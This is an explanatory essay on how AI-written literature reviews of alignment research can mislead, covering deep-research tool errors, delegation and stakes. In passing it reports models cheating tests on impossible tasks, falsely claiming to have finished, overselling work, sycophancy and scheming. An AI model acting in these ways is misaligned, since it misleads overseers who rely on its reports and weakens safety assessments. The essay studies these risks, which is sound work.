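# Distortion risk in AI-written reviews of the alignment literature

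## How AI-written reviews of alignment research are made

Alignment research is the technical study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It includes training methods, tests for deception, tools for inspecting a model's inner workings, and mathematical theory. The results are spread across many kinds of publication, so researchers depend on literature reviews, which collect the work on a question, summarize it and assess what it shows.

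Language models now do a growing share of the reviewing of alignment research. An AI-written synthesis is a review, survey or research summary for which a language model did most of the work of selecting sources, reading them or writing the text. People disagree about whether the field should hand over this work early. Some consider it safe to delegate because the sources are public and errors are easy to check. Others argue that invented citations and slanted summaries can change what researchers treat as settled without anyone noticing.

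### What a review does for the field

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third in an annual series and sorts about 800 links into some 70 research agendas. Its stated purposes include helping new researchers get oriented, learn their options and the existing critiques, and find people to ask for more information. It also records lines of work that failed. A newcomer who reads that an approach has failed will probably choose another, so even a list of links affects what researchers work on.

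Such a map is similarly useful to funders. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, paid for the review. Many entries list an agenda's critics and funders, sometimes with an estimate of its staff size, which anyone comparing proposals would want to know.

Reviews also supply evidence for judging whether a particular system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a given deployment context. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for future systems. If a safety case relies on a monitoring method, somebody has to establish what the literature shows about that method, and a mistake in doing so becomes a mistake in the safety case.

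### The steps of a deep-research tool

A deep-research tool is a language model that runs many searches by itself and returns a long report with citations. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides this process into four stages: planning, question development, web exploration and report generation. Seven smaller steps are more useful for locating errors: splitting the question, searching, opening pages, extracting claims, weighing them, writing, and attaching citations.

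Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one of its commercial tools in detail in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the work and assigns subtasks to several subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to search further. A separate program then adds the citations. The product may have changed since, but its division of labour is typical enough to serve as an example. Suppose a user asks, "Do lie detectors keep working on models trained against them?" A lie detector here is a classifier that flags a language model's deceptive statements.

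The tool first splits the question into subtasks, perhaps one on how the detectors work, one on their accuracy, and one on what happens when a developer trains a model to evade them. If the last subtask is missing, the review will answer the easier question of whether lie detectors work at all. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this restriction neglect, where a workable plan silently drops a condition that the user set. They tested six tools on 100 queries chosen to provoke errors. Among the five tools whose plans they could observe, the share of neglected conditions ranged from 4% to 28%, though these rates are not typical of ordinary use. Vague subtasks can also lead subagents to research the wrong topic or repeat each other's work. When Anthropic's lead agent passed on a short instruction about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated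 the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The tool next queries a search engine, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets. A source that ranks low may never reach the review. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms (sites built to rank well in search) over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic reports that instructions about source quality helped. In the lie-detector case, the risk is that the tool passes over a negative result on a researcher's blog in favor of several news items about the original detector. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also lists stopping too soon and repeatedly sending nearly the same unproductive query as failures.

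Opening the pages should correct a misleading snippet, but tools sometimes skip this step. Yu and colleagues call this surface-level skimming. A snippet might give a detector's headline accuracy, while the test against an evasive model appears deep in the paper. Other pages are dead, block automated visitors, or contain video that the tool cannot process. Readers of the finished review see only the sources that loaded.

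The tool extracts claims from the pages it has opened. If a detector caught nearly every lie told by one small model, the tool may record this as a claim about lie detectors in general. Zhan and colleagues distinguish claims that nothing in the retrieved material supports from claims that the cited document does not support, even if another retrieved document does. The latter are misattributed citations, which refer to real works that do not contain what the review credits to them.

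Weighing the claims is the step closest to a human reviewer's judgement. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) presents a system in which an aggregator agent is meant to merge overlapping evidence, reconcile or report conflicts, and discard weak material. Yu and colleagues found that, in practice, agents may leave contradictions unresolved and rely on whichever sources came early or stood out.

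Zhan and colleagues measured a related bias. They grouped retrieved passages by meaning and compared large and small groups among the most relevant quarter. The tools ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, and all six tools showed a difference in the same direction. Use of new material also dropped steeply late in a run, even when that material was more relevant. Five pages repeating a detector's original success would form a large group, while a single failed follow-up would form a small one. The gap of ten percentage points is modest, but it would make the failed follow-up more likely to be ignored.

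The tool then writes the review. If the user has asked for a table of detection rates before and after adversarial training, and no source gives one of the figures, the model may fill the cell with a plausible number from memory. Long runs can also drift from the original question towards whatever the collected pages discuss most. Even a report with no false sentences can mislead through selective framing, which is the choice of what to include, omit, emphasize or hedge.

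An AI tool can add citations after writing a report or while writing it. Anthropic's tool adds them to a finished report, using the documents it has gathered. The instructions in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, instead require the agent to cite every non-trivial factual claim from pages it has successfully visited. A tool that adds citations afterwards may match a finished sentence to a page that only shares its topic. Citing during writing makes this less likely, though a model can still cite a visited page for something it does not contain. A cruder error is to fabricate a citation, by referring to a work or linking to a page that does not exist.

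Some of these steps produce more errors than others. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, ran three models under two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, for a total of 2,790 runs. They divided each run into segments, had language models propose likely errors, and had human experts check the proposals. About two thirds of the runs contained at least one harmful error. After adjusting for how often each stage occurred, the researchers found that error rates were relatively low in retrieval and much higher in decision-making and finalization. Agents often introduced an unsupported claim early and later reused it as an established fact.

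Among the runs that reached the right answer, 36.9% still contained such an error, so a correct conclusion is poor evidence that the steps behind it were correct. The study's tasks had short answers that an examiner could mark right or wrong. Literature reviews have no answer key, so the study does not give an error rate for them.

### Three degrees of delegation

A researcher can delegate some of these steps to a model and do the rest themselves. At the lowest level of delegation, the model finds papers and a person reads them. At the middle level, the model also extracts and summarizes their contents. At the highest level, it judges what the papers show together.

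In 2022, Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered money for examples of work that AI might take over. Ought, which was developing the research assistant Elicit, suggested picking relevant papers from a long list, summarizing papers and blog posts for a newsletter, and forming a coherent view from conflicting evidence. A person can check a summary against a single document, but checking an overall judgement may require reading most of the literature. Omissions are hard to spot when a model picks the papers, because the person sees only the ones it returned.

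The Arb Research project used language models to varying degrees in its review. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team collected more than 3,000 candidate links and used a language model to filter them for relevance and assign them to agendas. The result had "systematic omissions". The team then went through the filtered links by hand. For most of the agendas without public outputs, it also asked people working on them whether it had missed anything. Language models extracted metadata and helped with the final formatting, closely supervised and given one simple task at a time. The team also asked a model to revise the taxonomy to fit the papers, which requires a judgement about the whole field, and the results "weren't very good".

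A commenter on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reported that one entry listed three works with correct links but titles that appeared to be invented, as well as a critique that had a placeholder address and did not seem to exist. The commenter suspected a language model. Elsewhere in the thread, the authors said they had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to their list of model uses. The cause remains uncertain, but metadata extraction or formatting could introduce a false title into a text that people wrote.

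### What is peculiar to the alignment literature

An alignment reviewer has to search more places than a medical reviewer, who can start from large indexes of journal articles. Arb Research drew on preprints, every post on the Alignment Forum, posts about AI on the discussion site LessWrong, and a year of Twitter. To find critiques, it used Google Scholar, links between forum posts, and manual searching. Company reports matter as well. OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, now run to about 60 pages and contain much of its public safety work. Much of this material is outside scholarly indexes, and a tool that favours highly ranked pages or formal papers will miss part of the debate.

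Some alignment work can't be reviewed because it isn't public. The review excluded private documents and chat servers, and it acknowledges that it mostly captured work that was already clear enough to write up as a paper. No tool limited to the public web can do much better on unpublished material, but a fluent report may not show that anything is missing.

The models under study also change quickly. In their 2026 analysis, Wang and colleagues used three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to look for errors in those runs. A finding about last year's models may still hold, but a summary that leaves out the model and the date turns it into a general claim. For the lie-detector query, that omission could matter more than any wrong number.

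Replications appear to be few, though the evidence is indirect. Arb Research describes technical critiques as "somewhat rare" and warns that its own coverage of them is probably poor. A review cannot average out one team's mistakes if no other team has tested the result. If there is only one critical post, a tool that gives more weight to repeated evidence is likely to underweight the source a careful reader would most want to see.

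### What makes a task low-stakes

The argument over early delegation turns partly on how much harm an error can do before somebody corrects it. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) gives a precise condition, which Buhl and colleagues restate in their safety-case paper. Let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, and let k be the delay before correction, counted in decisions. A setting is low-stakes if

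ρ × k is small relative to the total value at stake.

Christiano's original text is about retraining an AI system as it makes a series of decisions. Developers collect data on these decisions, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of that data. Given a perfect training objective, the aim is to keep the total shortfall against an aligned system within a constant multiple of ρk√T over T decisions. A hundred times as many decisions would then raise the bound only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The standard proof does not apply to neural networks, so Christiano argues for the bound only heuristically in that case.

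The low-stakes condition can be adapted to reviews by replacing retraining with correction. The relevant decisions are then those people make based on a review, such as starting a project, refusing a grant or accepting a safety argument. A task is low-stakes if the errors made before correction can do only a little damage in total. The √T guarantee does not carry over, because it depends on a system that keeps learning from its mistakes, and a published review does not change until someone edits it.

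The adaptation also makes k harder to know. A developer can schedule retraining, but an error in a review stays uncorrected until a reader notices it, and the people who relied on the review must then hear of the correction. Small individual losses are therefore not enough to make the task low-stakes. Christiano warns that many tiny changes, each harmless alone, can make a situation deteriorate if humans cannot understand what is happening.

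## The case for delegating literature synthesis early

A literature review looks like one of the safer pieces of alignment research to give to a language model. The case for doing so early rests on five premises:

1. Researchers cannot read everything that bears on their work.
2. The sources of a review are public.
3. A reader can trace a wrong claim to the source it misreports.
4. A review takes no action in the world.
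5. Somebody can correct it after publication.

The volume of reading is the reason to delegate, and the other four premises support the claim that delegating is safe. The low-stakes condition depends on ρ, the largest loss from a single decision, and k, the delay before correction. A review takes no action, so ρ should be small. Its sources are public, its claims are traceable and its errors are easy to correct, so k should be short. The tools must also be competent, because a fast review full of errors saves no work. These premises come from different people, some of whom would probably reject the conclusion.

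### Testing the premises

The easiest claim to accept is that so many papers appear each year that researchers struggle to keep up. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from this claim. Supporters of automating alignment research add that human experts may run out of time if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work stays at the pace of a small number of them.

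But the volume of reading also weakens the claim that readers will catch mistakes. The researchers who most need a review are those who have no time to read 200 papers, so they don't have time to check the review against those papers either.

Papers, forum posts and company reports are mostly public, so readers can check a review against them, though they may not do so. Judgements about the field often draw on other sources too. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) forecasts which research tasks AI will take over, relying partly on remarks by people at AI companies and research groups.

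Asai and colleagues hold the premise about tracing, since they require their system to place citations in the text so that researchers can follow its output back to the original literature. This works well for a sentence that has a citation, but not for an omission. A reader can look up an important study that a tool reports as missing from a review and decide whether it belongs there, but has nothing to look up when the tool reports that nothing is missing. Whether tracing protects readers therefore depends on how often citations are wrong, how much a review can mislead even when its citations are right, and how much a spot check catches.

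A review does not itself run code or spend money, as an agent that trains a model does, but the harm from its errors depends on how people use it. A wrong sentence in a newsletter may waste ten minutes of a reader's time, whereas the same sentence in a safety case could help to justify releasing a dangerous system. As a general statement about literature reviews, this premise is the weakest of the five because it holds for some uses and fails for others.

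An author can edit an online review within minutes of reading a complaint, but reaching the people who relied on the earlier version is harder. The premise that errors in reviews are easy to correct therefore depends on whether those errors disappear or spread into later work, which is an empirical question.

### Which research problems suit delegation

Discussions of automated alignment research suggest delegating problems that many AI agents can work on in parallel and that divide into short tasks. The work should also soon help align very capable systems, and AI companies should be able to recognise its value, because they will probably direct much of the available labour. Literature synthesis does well on most of these criteria. One agent can read about lie detectors while another reads about debate, and each paper is a task of manageable length. How much a review speeds up alignment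 depends on the question it answers.

Literature synthesis does much worse on another criterion: how easily work can look like progress without being any. In interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, researchers could get interesting-looking results by explaining part of a model's behaviour, but the part that matters for safety may have been in what they left unexplained. Such work can mislead without containing any false claims. Reviews carry the same risk, because a fluent summary of the wrong half of a literature reads just like a good one. Producing ten times as many reviews will help only if readers also get better at telling which ones are good.

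Africa gives a different list. In his view, AI automates a task sooner when people can easily verify the output, specify the task well, get fast feedback and supply plenty of training data, and later when the task combines many domains. He expects AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work, such as implementing a method from a paper, within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. But he suspects the judgements AI will automate last include "synthesizing across a body of work to update threat models", which are accounts of how an AI system could cause harm.

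Africa's forecast is one researcher's planning note, and he says the evidence on strategic judgement is mostly an absence of claims to have automated it. He also doesn't assess literature reviews in general. Still, the properties he uses separate the parts of a review fairly well. Extracting a detection rate from a paper is well specified and anyone with the paper can verify it, while deciding what 30 papers imply about a threat model is neither well specified nor verifiable in that way.

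Similarly, the wider argument for automating alignment research supports optimism mainly about work that experiments or proofs can test, because people have a good record of judging such work. Where people can only think and argue, as in philosophy or forecasting, disagreements can last for generations. Deciding whether five papers together justify relying on lie detectors requires this kind of argument, even if all five are experimental.

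According to Africa, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks independent lines of evidence could make safety cases reasonably verifiable. Africa notes that, if so, the field could do without much of the hardest judgement and would mainly have to weigh and assemble more ordinary evidence. That would make alignment easier, but it would also make literature synthesis more important, since reviews weigh and assemble evidence.

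### How well the tools perform

OpenScholar is among the best evidence that a tool can compete with experts on scientific questions. The system searches 45 million open-access papers and drafts an answer. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again where a comment identifies a gap, and checks that statements needing support have citations.

Asai and colleagues recruited doctoral students and scientists with doctorates to write 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, and to answer them using ordinary search tools and no language models. Each answer took 56 minutes on average. Sixteen scientists then compared these answers with OpenScholar's. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 51% of the time when it ran on a much smaller model. When GPT-4o answered without the search system,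 they preferred its answer only about a third of the time, and in other tests it invented 78–90% of its citations.

Length accounts for some of this preference. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, answers from OpenScholar's two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the humans. The study itself attributes the preference mainly to the greater breadth and depth of information in OpenScholar's answers. Experts given more than an hour might have closed the gap.

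The experts' preferences also did not match the quality of the citations. Asai and colleagues automatically scored each system from 0 to 100 on whether its statements had supporting citations and whether those citations were relevant. On the same 108 questions, the GPT-4o version, which the experts preferred, scored 37.5, while the small model scored 42.8. Expert approval is therefore poor evidence that a review is accurate, and most reviews receive no other check.

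OpenScholar would also miss the forum posts where much of the criticism in alignment appears, because its library consists of academic papers and its web search is limited to academic platforms. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. A press release from Nature Asia (2026) reports the researchers' warning that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes two successors from the same institute, Asta and DR Tulu. DR Tulu adds multi-step search.

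Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) make a bolder claim for PaperQA2, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. They wrote 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. The people competing against PaperQA2 held or were studying for doctorates in biology or a related science. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned more for correct answers.

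When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the humans. But it declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, and over the whole set the two were about level, at 66.0% and 67.7%. Its advantage came from being selective about which questions it answered. That is valuable in a reviewer, provided that the finished review shows where the tool declined to answer.

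Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 write encyclopedia articles on 240 human genes. Experts graded 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia pages without knowing the source of each. In the PaperQA2 articles, 13.5% of statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% on Wikipedia, a source people use every day. But specialists reviewing their own field should do better than Wikipedia's volunteers, and one unsupported statement in every seven or eight would be too many for a safety case.

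The study's last test deserves more attention from alignment researchers. PaperQA2 took claims from 93 biology papers and searched the literature for claims that contradicted them. It found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and human experts agreed with 70% of them. A false alarm wastes a little of an expert's time, but a real contradiction may expose a mistake that no human would have had time to look for. This makes finding contradictions a better task to delegate early than delivering a finished verdict on the literature.

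Medicine offers a stricter test because its systematic reviews set rules in advance for which studies to include and what to record. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* evaluates otto-SR, a workflow that screens articles, extracts data and rates each study's risk of bias. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR uses GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both from 2025. Graduate-level researchers also screened articles and extracted data for comparison.

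Among 32,357 articles from five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, while the humans found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest. Of 4,495 data points from seven reviews, otto-SR extracted 93.1% accurately and the humans 79.7%. These differences are large and are relevant to the step where omissions arise.

The researchers then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous medical reviews. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, where the original reviewers had found 64. In the updated analyses, two results became statistically significant and a third lost significance. According to an earlier conference abstract, all 12 reviews took two days. However, two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the screening and extraction before the final analysis, so the result is evidence only for a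 model working with two human checkers.

Trials that include writing have less favourable results. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, had language models screen articles and then draft text on two questions in liver medicine, and found that the models closed the gap only in screening. Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, compared humans with models on several tasks in a medical systematic review and concluded that the humans did better. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, kept two human screeners and added GPT-5 on three topics in orthopaedics.

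Most of these figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, so they probably understate what newer tools can do. They support delegating searching and extraction when people have written rules for what counts. This helps medical reviews, but alignment reviewers seldom have such rules. Researchers disagree about whether a given experiment tests deception at all, so there is no agreed list of such experiments to score a tool against.

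### When an experiment tests the review

In August 2026, Anthropic described automated alignment researchers that use literature reviews in a setting where mistakes do little harm. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had these agents work on ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than those in the trials above.

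For each fault, four agents first surveyed the known fixes. Five others read the survey, searched the web and proposed training methods, describing each in a short paper with at least five references. After a monitoring model approved the code, an agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours.

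The best method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the researchers' methods on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

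The survey seems to have contributed to these results. In a separate test on sycophancy, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20.7% for agents without it. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the difference may be partly luck, but it is still direct evidence that an AI-written synthesis can help alignment research.

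The benchmark makes this arrangement safe. If an agent misreads a paper and proposes a useless method, the score stays low and only half an hour of computing is wasted. In a version on Anthropic's website, Chen and colleagues write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper's wording, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is more cautious and fairer, since people chose the benchmarks and could have chosen badly. Chen and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

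Even here, the benchmark tests a trained model rather than the survey. An agent could misdescribe all five of its references and still propose a method that works. The monitors would not catch the errors, because they compare the agent's short paper with its code and not with the works it cites. If the survey omits a remedy, the agents might never try it, and no score would show the omission. Good results from these agents are therefore weak evidence that they read the literature accurately.

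The benchmark does let agents recover from a bad start. The agents leaned heavily on the dominant literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one established approach. On two other faults, they began with one kind of training and switched when another scored better. Readers of a free-standing review have no such scores to guide them. If the review wrongly reports that an approach has failed, researchers may drop the approach and never run the experiment that would expose the mistake.

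## The case that literature synthesis is a high-stakes task

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue against trusting this kind of work to AI too soon. They warn that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

They write about the overall safety assessment, not literature reviews as such. This assessment estimates the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents works with human researchers to gather evidence about its successor. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the generation after it. Forms of assessment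 include a safety case and "a compilation of empirical evidence", which comes close to a literature review.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about how well it was done. One of the paper's examples of a fuzzy task is deciding what a research paper implies, which is much of a reviewer's job.

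Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. It is hard to specify what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether the label is right. The danger lies in hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and whose outputs humans judge in systematically flawed ways. A second or third reader would catch many random mistakes, but readers who share a bias will approve the same error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

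Alignment has many such tasks because researchers cannot directly measure the property they care about. A developer who wants a model to code better can train it, run a benchmark and try again, but nobody can safely test a possibly misaligned system by giving it the means to do serious harm. Researchers instead study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. A reviewer of work on lie detectors has to make the same judgement. The detectors may work on a small model that researchers told to lie, but it is unclear how much this reveals about a capable model that lies for its own reasons.

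### Errors in a single piece of work

Bowkis and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two groups. One group, output-level failures, consists of mistakes in a single piece of research. If developers train an agent on flawed human feedback, the agent will make mistakes that later human reviewers are also unlikely to catch. In a literature review, an output-level failure would be a wrong account of what one paper shows.

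Most of the evidence that current models make such errors comes from other kinds of work, such as mathematical proofs that were convincing but false and coding tasks that were impossible to complete. On impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These conditions are extreme, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary reviews. The closest equivalent in a review is a question that no study has answered, where the honest response is to report a gap.

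Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that, in his experience, models often oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience rather than a measurement, but it may apply to literature synthesis because a review of 200 papers is a large task.

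### Sound studies, wrong total

A synthesis can be wrong even when every study in it is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they suggest that the risk is low. But all ten might rest on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten results are unreliable, and the true risk is much higher than the synthesis suggests.

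Some dependencies between papers are easy to see, as when two use the same interpretability technique. Others show up only when three or more papers are compared, because the errors of any two can look unrelated even though together they determine the errors of a third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly, for instance if a new agent gains an ability that many earlier papers assumed agents lacked.

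An illustration with invented numbers gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a reviewer is assessing the claim that lie detectors keep working on models trained against them. She starts with odds of 1 to 4 that it is true, a probability of 20%. She then finds five studies in its favour, and each result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her starting odds by 3 for each independent study. With n independent studies, her new odds are

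(1/4) × 3ⁿ.

If she treats all five studies as independent, the odds are 243 to 4, a probability of about 98%. But if all five used the same unrepresentative set of scripted lies, so that together they count as only one study, the odds are 3 to 4, or about 43%.

| Independent studies the five are worth | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 4 | 95% |
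| 5 | 98% |

The reviewer's miscount makes her almost certain of a claim that is probably false, even though she reported every study accurately and all five citations are correct.

Even a suspicion of a shared flaw should reduce her confidence a great deal. Suppose each study has a 75% chance of favouring the claim if it is true and a 25% chance if it is false, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. Suppose too that there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that would make all five studies favour the claim regardless of the truth. The five results together then multiply her odds by

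(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75⁵) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25⁵) ≈ 3.1,

which is about what a single study would do, and she ends at 44%. If the claim is false, five sound and independent studies would all favour it only about once in a thousand times. A 10% chance of a shared flaw is therefore a far better explanation for five wrong results in a row than bad luck. Lowering the chance of a flaw to 1% still leaves her at only 85%. Real studies seldom share a flaw this completely, so the true loss will usually be smaller.

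### Why readers may miss the errors

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research contains errors too. They give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder for people to spot, and these reasons apply to reviews to different degrees.

The concern about optimisation pressure applies to literature synthesis almost unchanged. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people overlook. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a related failure, sycophancy, in which an AI produces work that plays to its evaluators' biases. A researcher who already trusts lie detectors might receive a summary that favours that method and see no reason to check it. In the OpenScholar trial, the version that experts preferred had the lower citation score. This is consistent with evaluators overlooking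 errors, though the experts may simply have valued that version's breadth.

AI agents may also make alien mistakes, which do not resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In a literature review, the equivalent might be an invented reference with a plausible title. Few honest human reviewers would make that mistake, so a reader may not think to look for it. But a reader who does look can check the reference in a minute, so this reason is weaker for reviews.

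People who have to check a large volume of AI research quickly will miss more errors. The same is true of reviews, because a tool can write them faster than anyone can read their sources. Models with the same weights and training data may also repeat each other's errors, though how much this happens in reviews is an empirical question.

The one reason on the list that hardly applies yet is that humans cannot follow the arguments. Bowkis and colleagues are thinking of future solutions built on concepts unfamiliar to people. The alignment literature still consists mainly of arguments that people wrote for each other, which a competent reader can follow. This would change if agents began to write much of the literature that other agents review.

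Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate work by examining either the output or the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while most other people have to rely on the authors' reputation and on peer review. Readers of a literature review usually have to rely on the process too. They often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to get things right, but Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to obtain for an AI. If so, they have to examine the output more carefully.

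### How far the argument extends to reviews

The argument's points about fuzzy judgement and correlated evidence apply to reviews with little change. Any reviewer who does more than list papers has to decide what the papers imply and how much each adds to the others. Searching for papers and extracting results are crisper tasks, but they still involve judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that seemingly crisp tasks contain many small decisions, such as how to interpret a model's behaviour or present a result. Similarly, someone extracting a detection rate may have to choose among six rates in the same paper.

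It is less certain that human judgement of reviews is systematically flawed. The paper supports its general claim with the history of science and models' failures in mathematics and coding, neither of which measures how well experts judge a review. The claim is plausible when experts judge a review's verdict on a whole field, since alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, but much less plausible when they judge a sentence that reports one number from one paper.

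The extension is weakest on feedback. In most sciences, researchers make mistakes, build on them, discover that something is wrong and revise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot depend on this process, because an over-optimistic assessment might lead to the deployment of a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. They draw on Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), which describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients provides direct evidence but may kill someone, while a petri-dish experiment is safe but its result may not hold in people. The direct test of an alignment method for superintelligence would be to build a superintelligence with it and see whether a catastrophe followed.

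Checking a review against its sources is safe and direct. A reader who wants to know whether a study reported a 90% detection rate can open the study, and the check harms nobody even if the review turns out to be wrong. This step of the argument therefore fails for the accuracy of a review's reporting, but it still holds for any conclusion the review draws about future systems. For example, it may not be safe to verify the claim that detectors will work on the next generation of models. Many reviews both report findings and draw conclusions of this kind, sometimes in the same sentence.

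Even where checking is safe, nothing ensures that anyone does it. A review has no benchmark like the one used to score Anthropic's automated researchers, so its errors may go uncorrected for a long time because nobody looks for them.

Two passages in the paper come close to discussing reviews directly. In one, Bowkis and colleagues consider whether an agent could avoid the problem of correlated evidence by choosing a few key papers for the assessment. They object that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most. The same objection applies to any review in which a model selects the sources.

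The other passage is more favourable to AI-written synthesis. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research on "compactification", in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new outputs that people can check more easily. A separate agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the condensed version alone, and developers could train the first agent to make those predictions more accurate. This training might well reduce omissions, but it would reward agreement with the original conclusions whether or not they were true. A flaw shared by the original studies could therefore pass into the condensed version, and that version could still score highly.

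### What sets the stakes

None of this shows how much harm an error would do. In the terms of the low-stakes condition, an error can do at most ρ × k harm, where ρ is the largest loss from one decision and k is the number of decisions people base on the error before somebody corrects it.

Suppose a wrong claim in a review wastes at most 2 researcher-days for each bad decision it causes, perhaps because a researcher starts an experiment and soon sees that it is not worth continuing. If the claim appears in a private summary and leads to 5 bad decisions, it wastes at most 10 researcher-days. If it appears in a review that the whole field reads and leads to 200 bad decisions, it wastes at most 400, even though the model may have done the same work and made the same mistake in both cases.

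The number of misled decisions depends in turn on how many people use the review and how long the error lasts. These figures, again invented, separate the two:

| Where the error appears | Decisions misled per month | Time to correction | Total decisions | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private summary | 5 | 1 month | 5 | 10 days |
| Field-wide review, slow correction | 20 | 10 months | 200 | 400 days |
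| Field-wide review, quick correction | 20 | 1 week | 5 | 10 days |

A field-wide review that is quickly corrected does no more harm than the private summary. The type of task is the same in every row, so it cannot explain the difference in harm. It is therefore a mistake to classify literature synthesis in general as low-stakes or high-stakes.

In a hypothetical field of 500 researchers who each work 220 days a year, losing 400 days to an error would take up about 0.4% of the year's work. The field could easily absorb one such error. Fifty would waste about 18%, and readers might never connect the failed projects with the reviews that prompted them.

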